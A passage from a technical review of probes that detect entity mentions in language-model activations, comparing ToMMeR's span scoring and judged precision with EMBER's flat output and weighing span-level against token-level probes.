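The most relevant evidence from frozen models comes from ToMMeR, the mention probe by Morand and colleagues. It avoids flattening by scoring every run of up to 25 tokens separately. The main version has 264,198 parameters and uses the activations at layer 6 of a Llama model with about a billion parameters.

To score the span from token i to token j, ToMMeR first computes a matching score for pairs of tokens:

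m_ij = cos(W_Q h_i, W_K h_j)

W_Q and W_K are learned matrices that reduce each activation to 64 numbers, and the cosine measures how closely the two results align. A separate linear layer gives each token a value, v. A logistic model combines five numbers: the matching score between the first and last tokens, the highest and lowest matching scores between the later tokens of the span and its last token, v at the last token, and v at the token after it.

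In the running example, "New South Wales" and "University of New South Wales" both end at "Wales". They share the values at "Wales" and "Press", so only the matching scores can distinguish them. ToMMeR can accept both spans, one or neither.

It learned from 45,889 text samples in which GPT-3.5 had marked entities but no nested mentions. Morand and colleagues then tested it on 13 benchmarks without further training. The table gives its pooled results, in which large corpora count for more, and its results on four of the corpora. For the last two columns, they forced the output to be flat by repeatedly taking the highest-scoring remaining span and discarding any span that overlapped it.

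| Test data | Recall | Precision | Recall, flat output | Precision, flat output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 13, pooled | 92.6% | 23.2% | 84.0% | 31.2% |
| GENIA (nested) | 95.7% | 24.8% | 72.0% | 34.6% |
| ACE 2005 (nested) | 42.0% | 28.7% | 32.5% | 31.9% |
| CoNLL 2003 (flat) | 94.8% | 33.6% | 86.4% | 44.7% |
| NCBI diseases (flat) | 91.9% | 12.7% | 66.0% | 17.1% |

Flat output reduced ToMMeR's recall on GENIA by almost 24 points. Lost nested entities can explain only part of this drop, because only about 9% of entities in the usual version of GENIA contain another, and a flat output that kept all the others would lose only that 9%. Recall also fell by 26 points on the NCBI disease corpus, which has no nested labels. Much of the loss must come from cases where ToMMeR gave its highest score to a span that the annotators hadn't marked, and so discarded an overlapping span that they had marked.

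The low recall on ACE 2005 has a different cause. ACE annotators mark pronouns and include "the" in "the president", while ToMMeR had learned to mark only "president". A test that requires exact boundaries counts "president" alone as a miss.

### What the judged precision measures

More than three quarters of ToMMeR's predictions count as wrong when scored against the benchmark labels. To find out how many of these were real mentions that the annotators had left unmarked, Morand and colleagues used another language model, GPT-4.1 mini, to judge 10,000 predicted spans from GENIA and MultiNERD, a corpus of Wikipedia and news text. People then judged 1,800 of the spans without seeing GPT-4.1 mini's answers.

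| | MultiNERD | GENIA | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision according to the judge model | 92.8% | 92.3% | 92.6% |
| Spans judged by people | 1,200 | 600 | 1,800 |
| Agreement between people and the model | 91.5% | 78.5% | 87.2% |
| Agreement corrected for chance (Cohen's kappa) | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Corrected precision | 90.8% | 87.1% | 89.5% |

The correction subtracts the judge model's bias. On GENIA, the judge model accepted 80 spans that people rejected and rejected 49 that people accepted. The difference is 31 of 600, or 5.2 percentage points, which reduces 92.3% to 87.1%.

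The GENIA result is less reliable than it looks from the 78.5% agreement. When the people and the model both accept most spans, they will often agree by chance, and kappa, which corrects for this, is low at 0.24. The people were computer science researchers, not biologists, and Morand and colleagues say that both these researchers and the model had trouble with technical terms.

The judged precision also relies on a broader definition of "entity" than the benchmarks use. People and model both counted abstractions, numbers and ordinary objects as entities, and one accepted example is "second husband". The difference between 23.2% and 89.5% therefore comes from both nested names that annotators left out and kinds of entity that the benchmarks never covered. The published figures don't separate the two. A researcher could do so by sorting the accepted predictions by whether they are inside a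 labelled entity, and then checking which have one of the benchmark's types.

High recall alone is weak evidence that a probe has found mentions. Morand and colleagues also tried a version with only 2,279 parameters that combines the model's attention scores. Its pooled recall was 94.3%, slightly higher than the main version's, but its judged precision was 44.2%. It reached high recall partly by accepting far too many spans.

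Morand and colleagues also trained ToMMeR on other models and measured how much the predictions overlapped. Most left-to-right models had overlap scores above 75% with each other. Bidirectional models, such as BERT, overlapped with them about 10% less. Morand and colleagues hypothesize that bidirectional models lead to fewer nested predictions, perhaps because processing the whole sentence favours a single flat division. Counting the nested predictions from each model would test whether there are fewer, but testing the reason would need a separate experiment.

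ToMMeR performed almost as well on the first layer of the Llama model as on later ones. That fits the idea that models identify mentions early. It also makes the memorisation checks more important, because Hewitt and Liang found word identity easiest to read from a low layer.

### How EMBER handles overlapping spans

EMBER, the system that Popovič and Färber built from probes, also scores spans but produces flat output. Besides its token classifier, it has a second classifier that uses the attention weights between two tokens to predict whether they are the first and last tokens of a name. When predicted spans overlap, EMBER keeps only the one with the highest score, so it can't output both "New York" and "New York Film Festival", even if the activations represent both.

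The span classifier worked better when it could use the attention weights from the token after the name. That token often shows whether the name has ended, and ToMMeR uses it for a similar purpose.

EMBER's results show why it helps to score boundaries and types separately. On CoNLL 2003, the complete system with GPT-2 XL reached 85.1% F1, about ten points less than its type classifier reached when given the correct spans. On a corpus of chemicals and diseases, F1 was 98.9% for types and 75.5% for finding the mentions.

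Mention detection and entity typing can also fail independently. When Popovič and Färber ran EMBER on text that GPT-2 XL had generated, recall for mention detection was 18 points lower than on the human-written prompts, while the type score hardly changed. Retraining the span classifier on generated text removed most of the drop in recall. Someone who looked only at the combined score might have concluded that the model represents entity types less clearly in its own text.

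EMBER's best classifiers have a hidden layer of 4,096 units, which makes them much larger than the probes that memorised random labels in Hewitt and Liang's experiment. That size is reasonable for a practical tagger, but it makes EMBER's scores weaker evidence about how simply the model represents entities.

*On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* (Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski, 2025) also avoids labels for individual tokens. It tests whether a model can regenerate a complete name from an internal representation of it, and reports success even for names absent from the training data. A similar experiment could compare how well a model regenerates "New South Wales" and "University of New South Wales" from the activation at "Wales".

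### When to score spans instead of tokens

A span probe can give every annotated span its own label. The publisher, the university and the state become three positive examples, at tokens 1–6, 1–5 and 3–5. The probe can represent crossing spans just as easily, and it can represent coinciding spans if it has a separate output for each type. A span probe is usually better than any set of token labels for questions about boundaries or about one organisation inside another.

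Span probes also make it easier to avoid training on false negatives. A sentence of 30 tokens has 465 possible spans, most of which are obviously not names. Li, Liu and Shi fine-tuned a model on the labelled entities and a small random sample of the other spans. From a 30-token sentence, they would sample 11 spans, so any particular unlabelled name has only about a 2% chance of becoming a negative example. A random sample of 11 tokens would include any given token more than a third of the time. With 60% of the entity annotations in CoNLL 2003 deleted, their span model reached 87.7% F1, compared with 63.8% for the token tagger. The models differed in other ways too, so sampling may not explain the whole difference.

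If the 30-token sentence has three mentions, there are 154 negative spans for each positive one. ToMMeR compensates for this imbalance by giving positive examples more weight in the loss. Span probes depend on complete annotation as much as token probes do, because an unmarked inner name is still a false negative if it enters the loss.

Unlike a token probe, a span probe combines activations from several positions, so a good score doesn't show that any single activation represents the entity. The probe itself might learn that a typical first word and a typical last word belong together. A useful comparison is a probe of the same design trained on activations from a model with random weights.

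Token labels are the better choice when position matters, for example to find out whether the activation at "New" already reflects a place or whether the organisation is still readable at "Wales". They also suit a monitor that has to respond to each token as the model generates it. And they can mark the separate pieces of a mention that has a gap in it, which ToMMeR can't do because it is limited to continuous spans.

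If the question is only about the types of annotated spans, it is simpler to probe the last token of each span. When several spans end on the same token, as at "Wales", the probe needs either an independent output for each type or another input, such as the activation at the span's first token. Adding the first token's activation lets the probe distinguish the state from the university, but its result then no longer describes the activation at "Wales" alone.
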